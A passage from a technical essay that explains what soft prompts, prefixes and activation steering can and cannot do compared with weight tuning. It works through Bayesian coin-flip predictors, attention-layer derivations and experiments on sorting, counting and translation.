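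Weight tuning did better. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer and, on the LSTM, two of the three methods that tune only the embedding, only the readout, or both. These networks also stayed optimal beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. But tuning permanently changed the predictors, so anyone who still needs the original one for the random coin has to keep a copy of its weights.

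Lengthening the soft prompt from six positions to 25 improved it only marginally, and only in some cases, so a gap remained. Genewein and colleagues did not repeat the exhaustive search for hard prompts at this length, which would have required trying about 34 million sequences. For an ideal predictor, though, the proof already covers hard prompts of any length.

The number of trained parameters does not explain the difference. A soft prompt of 25 vectors has 3,200 parameters, while the LSTM's embedding and readout matrices have 256 each. Two of the three methods that tune one or both matrices succeeded, so at least one success came from tuning a single matrix. Tuning those 256 parameters worked better than tuning 3,200 in the prefix because it changed how the network responds to every flip.

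The experiment's implications for soft prompts in general are less clear. Genewein and colleagues write that optimal adaptation from random coins to the two-coin mixture "is not possible", and that soft prompts remain bound by the limits of the Bayesian theory. This is a theorem for an ideal predictor with hard prompts, but for soft prompts it is an observation about one LSTM design and one transformer design, with two prefix lengths and one search method. Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory does not strictly cover soft prompts. The tuning curves converge, so too little training is an unlikely explanation for the result, but gradient descent can also converge on a poor solution.

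If pretraining had produced the predictor that keeps a list of weighted biases instead of two counts, a soft prefix able to set the weights could have reached this target. A soft prompt also brought the untrained transformer close to the target over 50 flips. This suggests that pretraining on random coins left these two networks with an update rule that the soft prompts could not adapt to this target.

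### Where the soft prompt's gain could come from

Since soft prompts did improve on the untuned networks, it is worth asking whether they merely set the two counts to better values. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that a soft prefix could give the ideal random-coin predictor any starting counts, including fractions, so that its state is equivalent to a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The saving over a long sequence is then

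$$\tfrac12(a+b-2)\log 0.16 - \log B(a,b),$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which normalizes the density. This expression is concave in $a$ and $b$ and treats them alike, so its maximum has $a = b$. The best value is about 1.32, equivalent to starting with a third of a head and a third of a tail, and it saves 0.024 nats. Over 50 flips, the best starting counts are slightly smaller and save about 0.015 nats, out of a gap of 0.78.

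Better counts could therefore have almost no effect. Genewein and colleagues plot the soft prompt's gain without stating its size. Their plot has to fit regrets of around 2 nats, so a gain of 0.02 nats would be about one percent of its height and hard to tell from no gain. But they describe the soft prompt as bringing performance gains, which suggests a larger improvement. That would mean the soft prompt produces a state that no sequence of coin flips would, even with fractional flips.

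Such a state need not have two peaks. If the prefix spread all the weight evenly over biases between 0.1 and 0.9, the posterior would still be log-concave, but it would save about 0.15 nats over 50 flips, ten times as much as the best counts. In a network, this might just be a readout that never gives very high or very low probabilities. Only a saving well above half a nat would be hard to explain without two peaks.

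The calculation starts from an ideal predictor, but Genewein and colleagues measured the gain against a trained network that had seen no sequences longer than 100 flips. If that network had higher regret than the ideal predictor, part of the gain may also come from the soft prompt correcting the network's errors. Comparing the prompted network with the ideal random-coin predictor as well as with the untuned network would separate this part from the rest of the gain. The comparison would need only the regret curves that the experiment already produced.

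### Prompts that keep two tasks open

Some pretraining distributions allow a prompt to produce a mixture. Genewein and colleagues give two exceptions for coins. In one, pretraining uses only the biases 1/3 and 2/3, each with probability one half. Each head doubles the odds of the coin with bias 2/3 and each tail halves them, so a prompt with equally many heads and tails leaves the even mixture unchanged. A prompt with one extra head gives that coin a weight of 2/3 and the other a weight of 1/3. Prompts can therefore produce many different mixtures, but only of these two coins.

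In the other exception, the prior is uniform except for a gap between 1/3 and 2/3, which it rules out. The likelihood of a prompt with equally many heads and tails is highest at a bias of one half, and the nearest biases the prior allows are the edges of the gap. The posterior therefore has a peak at each edge, and a longer balanced prompt concentrates more of the weight there. After a hard prompt of 100 heads and 100 tails, the typical distance from the nearer edge is less than 0.01, and the model is close to the Bayes predictor for an even mixture of two coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3.

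Genewein and colleagues call such cases rare and somewhat artificial. That seems right for coins, but less obviously right for text. Documents fall into distinct kinds, such as English and French, with comparatively little in between, and a prompt equally probable in both languages would leave both possible. The task distribution behind ordinary text is unknown, and nobody has shown that it is log-concave.

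The balanced prompt in the gap example is also extremely unlikely as a sample. Even a coin of bias 1/3 produces 100 heads in 200 flips less than once in a million tries. Genewein and colleagues explain through entropy why prompts that keep tasks open tend to be unusual. On average, information about the sequence cannot increase uncertainty about the task:

$$H(\tau \mid X) \le H(\tau).$$

The left-hand side is an average over all the prompts $X$ that the pretraining distribution can produce. A typical prompt therefore narrows the task distribution, although some prompts can widen it.

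Their example is a prior that puts a small probability $\varepsilon$ on a coin that always lands tails and the rest on a fair coin. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the entropy of the prior is 0.06 nats, since the coin is almost certainly fair. After seven tails in a row, the probability of the all-tails coin is 0.56 and the entropy is 0.69 nats, nearly the maximum for two possibilities. A few more tails lower the entropy again, as the all-tails coin becomes much more likely than the fair one. Under this prior, a sequence begins with seven tails less than 2% of the time. Prompting with ordinary examples of a task usually makes the predictor narrower, and making it broader takes a prompt chosen to be surprising.

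For the random coin, even a surprising prompt cannot make the posterior broader than the prior, because the prior is uniform and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any density between 0 and 1.

### Mixing several prompted copies

If one prompt can make the model a good predictor for each coin separately, two copies with different prompts can cover the mixture. Wenliang and colleagues suggest this approach, and they point to existing methods for language models that use mixtures of prompts. For the two-coin target, let $s_A$ be a prefix for the coin of bias 0.2 and $s_B$ one for the coin of bias 0.8. The combined predictor gives a sequence the probability

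$$q(x_{1:N}) = \tfrac12\,\pi_\theta(x_{1:N} \mid s_A) + \tfrac12\,\pi_\theta(x_{1:N} \mid s_B).$$

The average has to be over whole sequences. The two copies start with equal weights, and Bayes' rule updates these weights after each flip. After a few flips, one copy has nearly all the weight. Averaging the two next-flip predictions with fixed weights would instead give about 0.5 on every flip, which is right only at the start.

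Because KL divergence is convex, the combined predictor's excess loss on the mixture is at most the average of the two copies' excess losses on their own coins. A prompt of one head and five tails has an excess loss of 0.57 nats over 50 flips on the coin of bias 0.2, and a prompt of five heads and one tail has the same excess loss on the coin of bias 0.8. Even with these short hard prompts, the combined predictor's excess loss relative to the mixture's Bayes predictor is at most 0.57 nats, compared with 0.78 for the unprompted model. With a near-optimal soft prompt for each coin, the excess would be negligible.

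Combining separately prompted copies of the model doesn't contradict the limits on a single prefix, because the weights on the copies and the rule for updating them are outside the frozen model. They make it possible to decide between two coins while ignoring every bias in between, which the model's own update rule can't do. The method needs one forward pass per copy for every token, and someone has to know what the components are and find a prompt for each, so it is easy for a mixture of two tasks but not for a mixture of a thousand.

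Generating sequences from the mixture is easier than predicting them. We can sample from $q$ with a single copy of the model by choosing one of the two prompts at random before each sequence and keeping it until the sequence ends. We need the second copy only to predict a sequence from another source, which requires inferring which coin produced it.

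## New tasks, and what a prefix can change in an attention layer

Pretraining on the random coin includes coins like both of those in the two-coin mixture, and the difficulty is getting the model to treat both as possible at once. Genewein and colleagues argue that optimal prompting may also fail for a separate reason, when the target includes a task that is "substantially" new relative to pretraining. Their coin experiments don't test this claim, because the random coin covers every bias. As evidence, they cite Petrov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on sorting and counting and attributed the failures of prefixes to how attention works.

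### What counts as a new task

A new task must have zero probability under pretraining, $P^{\mathrm{Pre}}(\tau^*) = 0$. That condition alone would make every exact bias new to a predictor pretrained on the random coin. Genewein and colleagues therefore also require that a substantially new task need behaviour different from that of every predictor in the pretraining mixture. They state that a coin bias that never came up during pretraining on the random coin does not count as substantially new.

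The ideal predictor's excess loss per flip falls towards zero if the target coin lies within the learned range, but otherwise settles at the KL divergence between the target coin and the nearest coin in the pretraining mixture.

There is no such test for text. Genewein and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say what is substantially new to the largest models, because nobody knows their pretraining distribution explicitly and the models can run sophisticated algorithms on their input.

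### A coin of bias 0.6

Take the ideal predictor pretrained on an even mixture of coins with bias 0.2 and 0.7, and let the target be a coin of bias 0.6. The predictor's state is a single number, the weight $w$ on the coin of bias 0.7, and its probability of heads is $0.2 + 0.5w$. A weight of 0.8 makes this exactly 0.6. Suppose that a soft prefix could set the weight to that value. The predictor would then behave as follows, although the correct prediction is 0.6 in every row:

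| Flips after the prefix | Odds in favour of the 0.7 coin | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 0.600 |
| One head | 14 to 1 | 0.667 |
| One tail | 1.5 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 145 to 1 | 0.697 |
| 12 heads, 8 tails | 5,300 to 1 | 0.700 |

Flips from the target raise the log odds of the 0.7 coin by an average of

$$0.6\log\frac{0.7}{0.2} + 0.4\log\frac{0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.36 \text{ nats per flip.}$$

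The predictor soon puts nearly all its weight on that coin, so its excess loss settles at the same level as after a hard prompt:

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per flip.}$$

The prefix makes the first prediction correct, but the frozen update then shifts the weight toward one coin or the other after every flip, whereas the target requires the predictor to ignore the flips. The weight stays fixed only if it is exactly 0 or 1, and neither value gives a prediction of 0.6.

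Over 50 flips, putting all the starting weight on the 0.7 coin loses 1.13 nats, and no other starting weight does noticeably better. A starting weight of 0.8, which matches the first prediction, loses 1.33 nats. Over 200 flips, the loss from putting all the weight on the 0.7 coin rises to 4.5 nats. A predictor pretrained on the random coin loses only 1.95 nats on the same 200 flips with no prefix, because its pretraining covered a bias of 0.6.

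A trained network might still have a state in which its prediction stays at 0.6 whatever input follows. To say more about what a prefix can do in a transformer, we have to look at how it affects attention.

### One attention head with a prefix

An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions and turns the scores into weights. Let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$, and let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the head's frozen query, key and value matrices. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

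$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top H x_j}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad H = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

where $k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Without a prefix, the attention weights and the head's output are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}, \qquad t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

Now place one trained vector $s$ before the content, and let $z_{is}$ be the score that position $i$ gives to it. The share of attention that goes to the prefix is

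$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_{is}}}{e^{z_{is}} + \sum_r e^{z_{ir}}}.$$

For a content token, the numerator $e^{z_{ij}}$ stays the same and only the denominator grows. Its new weight is therefore

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - \alpha_i) A_{ij} .$$

The prefix scales down all the content weights by the same factor. If a position gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the prefix takes 40% of the attention, the weights become 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The first token still has the largest weight, and the ratios haven't changed. The head's output becomes

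$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1 - \alpha_i)\, t_i .$$

With a longer prefix $s_1, \dots, s_L$, the single prefix term becomes a sum:

$$t'_i = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \alpha_{im} W_V s_m + \Big(1 - \sum_{m=1}^{L} \alpha_{im}\Big) t_i .$$

The added term always lies in the span of the vectors $W_V s_m$, which has at most $L$ dimensions, and the content affects only how much of each vector the head adds. Weight tuning can change the attention pattern more, because changing $H$ to $H + \Delta H$ adds a different amount, $x_i^\top \Delta H x_j/\sqrt{k}$, to the score of each token $j$. It can therefore move the largest attention weight from one token to another.

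The derivation also covers soft and hard prompts placed before the input. In a left-to-right model, the vectors at the prompt's positions don't depend on later tokens, so in each layer they are the same for every input. Petrov and colleagues note that the result need not hold for prompts placed after the input, because their vectors in deeper layers depend on the input.

A fixed pattern still allows useful changes. Suppose that a head gives every coin flip equal attention, with a value of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the prefix receives as much attention as $M$ flips and has an average value of $m$, the output after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

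$$\frac{Mm + h}{M + h + t}.$$

With $M = 2$ and $m = \tfrac12$, this is Laplace's rule. The prefix's share of the attention shrinks as the sequence grows.

### How much of the added space a prefix uses

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) described a prefix as a computation that runs in parallel with the attention layer, with a gate that controls how the two outputs are mixed. By its analysis, a prefix with at least as many vectors as a head has dimensions can make a full-rank change to the head's output. Petrov and colleagues later used similar algebra to study which tasks a prefix can learn.

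They first checked the formula on LLaMA-7B. They placed a prefix of length one before a table-to-text example from the DART dataset and examined a head in the first layer. After they rescaled the content weights to sum to 1, the attention pattern matched the pattern without the prefix, and the head's activations matched the predicted mixture. Since the formula is an identity, this mainly confirms that it describes the actual architecture.

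Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix of ten vectors for GPT-2 to classify emotions in text, then measured how attention was spread over those vectors for different inputs. In the first layer, the distribution hardly changed, so the prefix added a vector in almost the same direction for every input instead of using ten dimensions. In the third layer, the attention to three of the ten positions varied considerably. The researchers suggest that two requirements on each prefix vector compete, since its product with $W_K$ must attract attention while its product with $W_V$ must supply a useful change.

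### Tests on sorting, counting and translation

Petrov and colleagues then trained small transformers on tasks where they controlled all the pretraining data. All the prefixes are layer-wise. The four tasks in the table are sorting ten digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit.

| Pretraining | Target | Prefix length | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with weight tuning |
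|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 1 | 0% | 85% (full) |
| Four tasks | Each of the four | 1 | 90–98% | High (full) |
| Four tasks | Sort ascending, then add one | 12 | 93% | Not reported |
| Four tasks | Count equal digits | 12 | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |
| English to German | English to Spanish | 66 | 0.18% | 94.8% (LoRA) |

The first test used a transformer with one layer and one head. After pretraining, it sorted 91% of sequences correctly into ascending order. Its head attended to the smallest digits first and then to larger ones. Full weight tuning reversed this pattern. With a prefix, the head still attended to the smallest digits first, and the model never produced a correct descending sequence in any of ten training runs.

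The fixed pattern helps explain this failure but doesn't prove that it had to happen. The head's output is a weighted average over all the digits, so it still contains some information about the large ones. The frozen feed-forward network (MLP) after the attention step would have to turn that information into the right answer, and in this model it evidently didn't with any prefix that training found. Petrov and colleagues report this test only for a prefix of one vector.

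In the second test, a one-layer transformer with four heads was pretrained on all four tasks in equal proportion. The input did not indicate which task to perform, so the pretrained model solved each about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector could select any one of them. In the Bayesian terms used for coins, the prefix moved the model from an even mixture of the pretraining tasks to one of them.

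Petrov and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the attention layer's output at the last input position. Without a prefix, that output did not predict which kind of answer would follow. With prefixes, the outputs formed a cluster for each task. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the heads work on all the tasks in parallel and that the added vector determines which result the MLP uses. Differences between heads may also contribute, since the formula allows a prefix to take a different share of attention in each one, and a head that gives the prefix nearly all its attention stops responding to the content.

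### Combined skills and the definition of "new"

The third test complicates the definition of a new task. It requires the model to sort the digits and add one to each. For the input 3, 0, 0, 1, the correct answer is 1, 1, 2, 4, which none of the four pretraining tasks produces. An ideal Bayes predictor for those tasks would give that answer zero probability, and no hard prompt could change this. Yet a prefix of 12 vectors brought a 40-layer transformer to 93% accuracy.

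The task is new by Genewein and colleagues' wording because it requires behaviour different from any single predictor in the mixture, but Petrov and colleagues do not consider it completely new, since the model has learned both of the skills it combines. The double histogram, which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, is new by both accounts, and the same 40-layer model reached only 1% on it with a prefix. The difference matters in practice because many useful requests combine familiar operations in ways that pretraining may not have included.

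A wider set of experiments mostly supports the skill account. Petrov and colleagues pretrained models on seven tasks, including adding one, taking remainders and selecting digits smaller than the first. Prefixes could then make the models add two or three, apply two learned operations in turn, or select the opposite set of digits.

Another target keeps only the digits that occur at least $N$ times, where $N$ is the first digit, and replaces the rest with zeros. This seems to require counting, but the 16-layer and 32-layer models reached about 50% accuracy with a prefix of 100 vectors. Petrov and colleagues conclude that combining learned skills may not fully explain which tasks work. But a model may not need to count much to reach that score. If the ten digits are drawn uniformly from 0 to 7, a model that copies the input when $N$ is 0 or 1 and otherwise outputs only zeros would be right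 about 76% of the time.

Training can also fail on a target that a prefix can reach. With a prefix of 50 vectors, a 32-layer model did not recover three of its four pretraining tasks, although it did with prefixes of 10 and 100 vectors. Petrov and colleagues ran that configuration only once. An accuracy of zero is therefore evidence that no suitable prefix exists, but not proof.

### What the LoRA comparisons add

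For the double histogram, a four-layer model reached 92% with LoRA and 0% with a 12-vector prefix. Both methods trained the same number of parameters, so parameter count cannot explain the gap. Frozen attention matrices alone cannot explain it either, because the experiment applied LoRA only to the MLPs and the attention matrices stayed frozen under both methods. Changing the MLPs altered what later attention layers received, and that was enough to learn the task. A prefix also alters what later layers receive, but apparently not in a way that made counting possible.

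The translation test requires memorization rather than an algorithm. Petrov and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the German equivalents of 4,921 English words, then tried to adapt it to Spanish. With the prefix, the model translated about ten words correctly, such as "solar" and "orbital", which are the same in both languages. LoRA learned nearly all the translations with about the same number of parameters and half as many training steps. The test used the training words, so it didn't measure generalization, and the prefix failed to store the translations in a form the model could use.

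### Two examples that no prompt can fit

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) construct a dataset of two examples and prove that no soft prompt, however long, can make a given single-layer transformer memorize it. The proof rules out bad training as an explanation for the failure.

Both inputs end with the same token, $x_0$, but the required outputs at that token differ. Let $v$ be the output that the attention head would have at $x_0$ if it attended only to the prompt. Since the last token is the same in both examples, so is $v$. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the corresponding outputs if the head attended only to the content of the first or second example. The layer adds $x_0$ to the attention output and passes the sum to its MLP. Suppose the MLP gives the required outputs only for the sums $a$ and $b$. A successful prompt must then satisfy

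$$\lambda_1 v + (1-\lambda_1)c_1 + x_0 = a, \qquad \lambda_2 v + (1-\lambda_2)c_2 + x_0 = b,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the prompt's shares of the attention, both strictly between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues choose the inputs so that $c_1$ is perpendicular to $c_2$, to $a - x_0$ and to $b - x_0$. Taking the dot product of each equation with $c_1$ gives

$$v \cdot c_1 = -\frac{1-\lambda_1}{\lambda_1}\,\|c_1\|^2 < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v \cdot c_1 = 0 .$$

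No vector $v$ can satisfy both. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it only gives more ways to produce $v$. Tuning the MLP avoids the contradiction, because the MLP receives different vectors in the two examples and can learn to map each to its own output.

The theorem requires the frozen layer's attention matrices to have full rank and the vectors to have enough dimensions for the perpendicular choices. Four dimensions are enough if the MLP's weights are small enough to make it invertible. Wang and colleagues also tested the construction numerically with ten-dimensional vectors. The error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while MLP tuning and LoRA reduced it almost to zero. The prompt therefore missed the targets by a clear margin, whereas the theorem shows only that it cannot match them exactly.

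Wang and colleagues choose a transformer first and then build a dataset that prompt tuning cannot make it fit, so their theorem does not identify a task on which prompt tuning fails for every transformer. Their numerical test also used randomly initialized weights, not a pretrained model. In the same paper, they construct a transformer that can approximate a broad class of functions when given suitable prompts.

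They have a weaker result for deeper networks. If any change in the input to an attention block or MLP produces a smaller change in its output, the network is invertible, so two different inputs never produce exactly the same output. No prompt within a given size limit can then fit a dataset that requires two different inputs to have the same output. This hardly restricts classification, because two different output vectors can lead to the same label. When Wang and colleagues tuned soft prompts on LLaMA-7B, the prompts grew in size until the training loss levelled off, so a limit on prompt size may not hold during ordinary tuning. They leave a multi-layer version of the two-example theorem as an open problem.

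### What changes in the next layer

The fixed attention pattern applies when we compare one layer with and without a prefix while keeping its other inputs the same. In a deep network, a prefix in the first layer changes the inputs to the second. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Write $\mu = W_V s$ for the vector that the first layer's prefix adds, and let $H$ now belong to the second layer. Apart from the factor $1/\sqrt{k}$, the second layer's score between content positions $i$ and $j$ is

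$$\begin{aligned}
&(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, t_i^\top H t_j + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, \mu^\top H t_j \\
&\quad + (1-\alpha_i)\alpha_j\, t_i^\top H \mu + \alpha_i\alpha_j\, \mu^\top H \mu .
\end{aligned}$$

The term $\mu^\top H t_j$ can favour some content tokens over others, so the prefix can change which token receives the most attention. A second-layer head that normally attends most to small digits might attend most to large ones instead, if some available $\mu$ produces the right scores. We can therefore infer little from the one-layer sorting failure about whether a deeper ascending sorter could learn to sort in descending order.

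Petrov and colleagues reply that the change is still more limited than what weight tuning allows. Only the term $t_i^\top H t_j$ compares the contents of two positions, and the prefix can rescale it but cannot replace $H$. Adding MLPs allows a much wider range of effects, since they apply nonlinear functions to the shifted vectors. Petrov and colleagues argue that even with MLPs, prefix tuning is likely less expressive than weight tuning, but they give no general proof.

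*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) questions whether the attention limit explains poor results in language models. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more, but performance remained poor. This is consistent with the one-layer formula, because taking attention away from the content already changes the overall pattern, and later layers can change the relative weights too. But it is evidence against attributing every failure in a deep model to a fixed attention pattern.

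Petrov and colleagues state the claim cautiously in the abstract of their published paper, writing that prefixes "may not be able to learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In the introduction they write more firmly that prefixes "cannot learn completely new behaviors", and Genewein and colleagues cite the work in similarly firm terms. The evidence supports only the cautious version. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, and their constructions include transformers that a prefix can steer very widely.

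### Whether weights can absorb a prefix

After training, LoRA's matrices can be merged into the frozen weights, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that a generic prefix for a single attention head cannot be merged into that head's weights. They wrote this technical report with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and did not submit it to a journal or conference.

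An input of one token is enough to see why. Without a prefix, the token can attend only to itself, so the head's output is $W_V x$ whatever the query and key matrices are. Doubling $x$ doubles the output. With a prefix, the token divides its attention, and the division depends on $x$. In a one-dimensional head where all three matrices equal 1, a prefix vector of zero gives the output

$$\frac{x\,e^{x^2}}{1 + e^{x^2}} .$$

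This is 0.73 for $x = 1$ and 1.96 for $x = 2$, more than double. No new values for the three matrices can reproduce that response.

Petrov and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as strictly more powerful than a prefix. Within one head, however, each method can do something the other can't. Weight tuning can change the order of the content weights, and a prefix can make the response to a lone token nonlinear. Full fine-tuning might still imitate the prefix by changing other parts of the network, such as the MLPs. Li and colleagues prove only that changing the head's own weights cannot reproduce the prefix's effect.

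They also state more exactly where the fixed-pattern result holds. At every layer, the ratios between content weights are the same as they would be if we removed that layer's prefix and left the layer's other inputs unchanged. These ratios match those of the original pretrained model only at the lowest layer with a prefix.

### When steering one token has the same effect

Another way to imitate a prompt is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal representation of a token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when steering can reproduce the effect of an extra prompt token on an attention head.

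Suppose that an existing token has unnormalized attention weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and that the prompt token would have $a_p$ and $v_p$. The head's output depends only on the total attention weight and the weighted sum of values. One token can therefore replace both if it has

$$a = a_t + a_p, \qquad v = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

Steering has to set both the token's attention score and its value with a single added vector. Zhu and Zhu prove that this is possible if some direction changes the score without changing the value. One part of the vector can then set the value, and a second part, along that direction, can correct the score.

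This vector is exact for one query. Other positions in the sequence usually have different queries and attend to the prompt differently. The vector stays exact if the change in query is perpendicular to certain differences between the tokens' keys. For one prompt token and one steered token, this leaves all but one or two of the query's dimensions free. For queries that don't meet this condition, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set of queries that do. Longer prompts usually add restrictions, and steering more tokens with the same vector can too.

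Tests on the language model OLMo 3 7B followed this pattern. The error was very small when the query stayed within the matching set and grew as the query moved away from it. The error also tended to increase with the number of prompt or steered tokens. The proofs apply to one layer with the surrounding representations held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on the whole model.

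The exact match also shows that any argument based on attention weights alone is incomplete. Adding a prompt token leaves the relative weights of the existing tokens unchanged, while steering one of those tokens generally changes its weight relative to the others. Both can still produce the same head output, which is all that later layers receive from the head.

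## Models that a prompt can steer almost anywhere

The failures so far involve predictors pretrained on coin flips and transformers trained on sorting, counting or word lists. Other proofs show that one frozen model can imitate almost any function, or almost any source of sequences, given the right prompt. These results are compatible with the failures because they hold under different conditions. Most of the proofs use weights or pretraining data chosen for the purpose. In the rest, the model either answers a single query instead of predicting a sequence, or is changed in ways that go beyond a prompt. Some of the prompts are also extremely long.

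### Codes for ideal predictors

Genewein and colleagues build an ideal predictor that reads its prompt as a program. They start with all mixtures of coins whose prior a computer can calculate. Each prior $w$ has a code $p$, a binary string that works as a program for computing it. Each code then defines a source, which first emits the code itself and afterwards flips coins according to the prior:

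$$\nu_p(x_{1:n}) = [x_{<\ell} = p]\;\zeta_w(x_{\ell:n})$$

The bracket equals 1 if the sequence begins with $p$ and 0 otherwise, $\ell - 1$ is the length of $p$, and $\zeta_w$ is the distribution of flips under the prior $w$. Pretraining draws one of these sources for each sequence and gives every code some positive probability. No code is the beginning of another, so the prompt $p$ rules out every source except $\nu_p$. The Bayes predictor for this pretraining mixture then satisfies

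$$\xi(x \mid p) = \zeta_w(x) \quad \text{for every sequence } x.$$

The match is exact at any length, and the prompt is only as long as the program.

Suppose there are only three codes: H for the random coin, TT for the single coin of bias 0.2, and TH for the two-coin mixture. After the prompt TH, the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.50, rising to 0.68 after a head, as the two-coin mixture requires. After HT, it gives heads a probability of 0.33, because the H selects the random coin and the tail counts as that coin's first flip. By contrast, the predictor pretrained on the random coin makes the same predictions after both prompts.

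Here the pretraining data includes the code, whereas in an earlier example two people agreed on such a code but the random-coin predictor had no access to it. The construction is also consistent with the rule that a long hard prompt usually selects a single pretraining task, because each mixture of coins is now its own task. Genewein and colleagues call this class of sources very artificial, but note that the same construction works for any list of target distributions, not only mixtures of coins.

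### Samples as prompts

The other construction uses ordinary data from the target as the prompt. It divides each sequence into segments of increasing length, for example 2, 4, 8 and 16 flips. To turn a target distribution $\zeta$ into a source, it draws an independent sequence from $\zeta$ for each segment. For the two-coin mixture, the source picks one of the two coins at the start of each segment and uses it until the segment ends. Pretraining uses a mixture of the sources built this way from a list of targets.

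The prompt for $\zeta$ is a sequence of segments sampled from $\zeta$, ending at a segment boundary. If the prompt is long enough, the predictor's distribution for the next segment is $\zeta$ or almost indistinguishable from it. The proof uses a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which implies that the predictor's forecasts over any fixed number of future tokens converge to those of the true source.

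To estimate the length roughly, suppose the only candidates are the two-coin mixture and the random coin, equally likely at first, and every segment has 50 flips. Each segment from the mixture adds an average of 0.78 nats to the log odds in the mixture's favour, the divergence between the two sources over 50 flips. Six segments, or 300 flips, therefore give odds of about 100 to 1.

The same flips would mislead a predictor pretrained on the random coin, because the coin never changed within a pretraining sequence. For a predictor pretrained with segments, they are evidence about how the source chooses its coins.

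The match lasts only until the end of the next segment, when the predictor allows for a new coin. Longer target sequences therefore need both longer prompts and longer segments, so the construction lets the segments grow. Neither restriction applies when the prompt is a program.

### Solomonoff's predictor and the open problem

Solomonoff's predictor, usually written $M$, mixes over all computer programs, so nobody has to design a special class of sources for it. If a target $\zeta$ and the segment boundaries are computable, the segmented source $\nu_\zeta$ is computable too, and $M$ already includes it:

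$$M(x) \ge c\,\nu_\zeta(x) \quad \text{for some constant } c > 0.$$

The argument for samples then also applies to distributions. For any computable distribution $\zeta$, there is a hard prompt $y$ such that $M(x \mid y) \approx \zeta(x)$. Therefore, no general limit on hard prompts holds for every predictor.

The constant $c$ is roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu_\zeta$. If $K$ is 1,000, the excess losses over all segments add up to at most 693 nats. It therefore takes about 69,000 segments to guarantee that at least one has an excess of at most 0.01 nats. If each segment covers 50 flips, the prompt needs about 3.5 million flips. The true requirement could be far smaller. The same kind of bound gave 3,450 flips for a predictor limited to two coins, although four were enough.

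Genewein and colleagues leave open whether $M$ also has efficient prompts, meaning short ones whose accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the sequence that follows. The obvious candidate, a prompt that spells out a program for the target, may not work because $M$ treats the program as data. $M$ includes a source that emits those bits and then behaves as the program specifies, but it also includes sources that emit the same bits and continue differently, and the prompt alone does not rule them out.

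### A lookup table in one vector

Among transformers, the clearest construction comes from Petrov and colleagues, in the same paper that reports failures on sorting and counting. They consider rules that answer one token with another. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^V$ such rules, and a prompt of one hard token can select at most $V$ of them. They build a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can select any rule $m$:

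$$s = \left(\frac{m(1)}{V}, \dots, \frac{m(V)}{V}\right)$$

The vector's entries list the answers in order. With three tokens, the rule that maps 1 to 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2 becomes $(1, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. The user's token determines which entry the network reads, and the network converts that entry back into a token. A soft token can encode any of the 27 rules this way, compared with three for a hard token. The network has one attention layer with two heads, followed by a three-layer MLP.

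Petrov and colleagues set the weights by hand to do this lookup, so the prompt doesn't have to change which content tokens the heads attend to. The vector needs one entry for every possible input. Longer answers require a longer prompt, and longer inputs require a deeper network.

The network also produces a single answer, but matching a distribution over sequences requires the correct probability after every history. A table of those probabilities would have 1,023 entries for sequences of ten flips and about $10^{15}$ for sequences of 50. If the frozen network already counted heads and tails, a table for any mixture of coins would need only 1,275 entries for 50 flips. Much of a prompt's apparent power can therefore depend on what the update computes before the table lookup.

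Whatever the model's weights are, a prompt must contain enough information to identify the rule. Selecting one of $V^V$ rules takes $V \log_2 V$ bits, or about 479,000 bits for LLaMA-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. One soft-prompt vector for that model has 4,096 numbers, which hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, so a prompt needs at least eight vectors to select an arbitrary rule. The number of bits a prompt can hold grows only in proportion to its length.

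Petrov and colleagues also tried LLaMA-7B. They prompted it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively. A vector can therefore produce more outputs than a token can in a real pretrained model. The count does not show whether someone could make the model produce a particular output chosen in advance, which is a much harder question.

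### Transformers built to run a prompt

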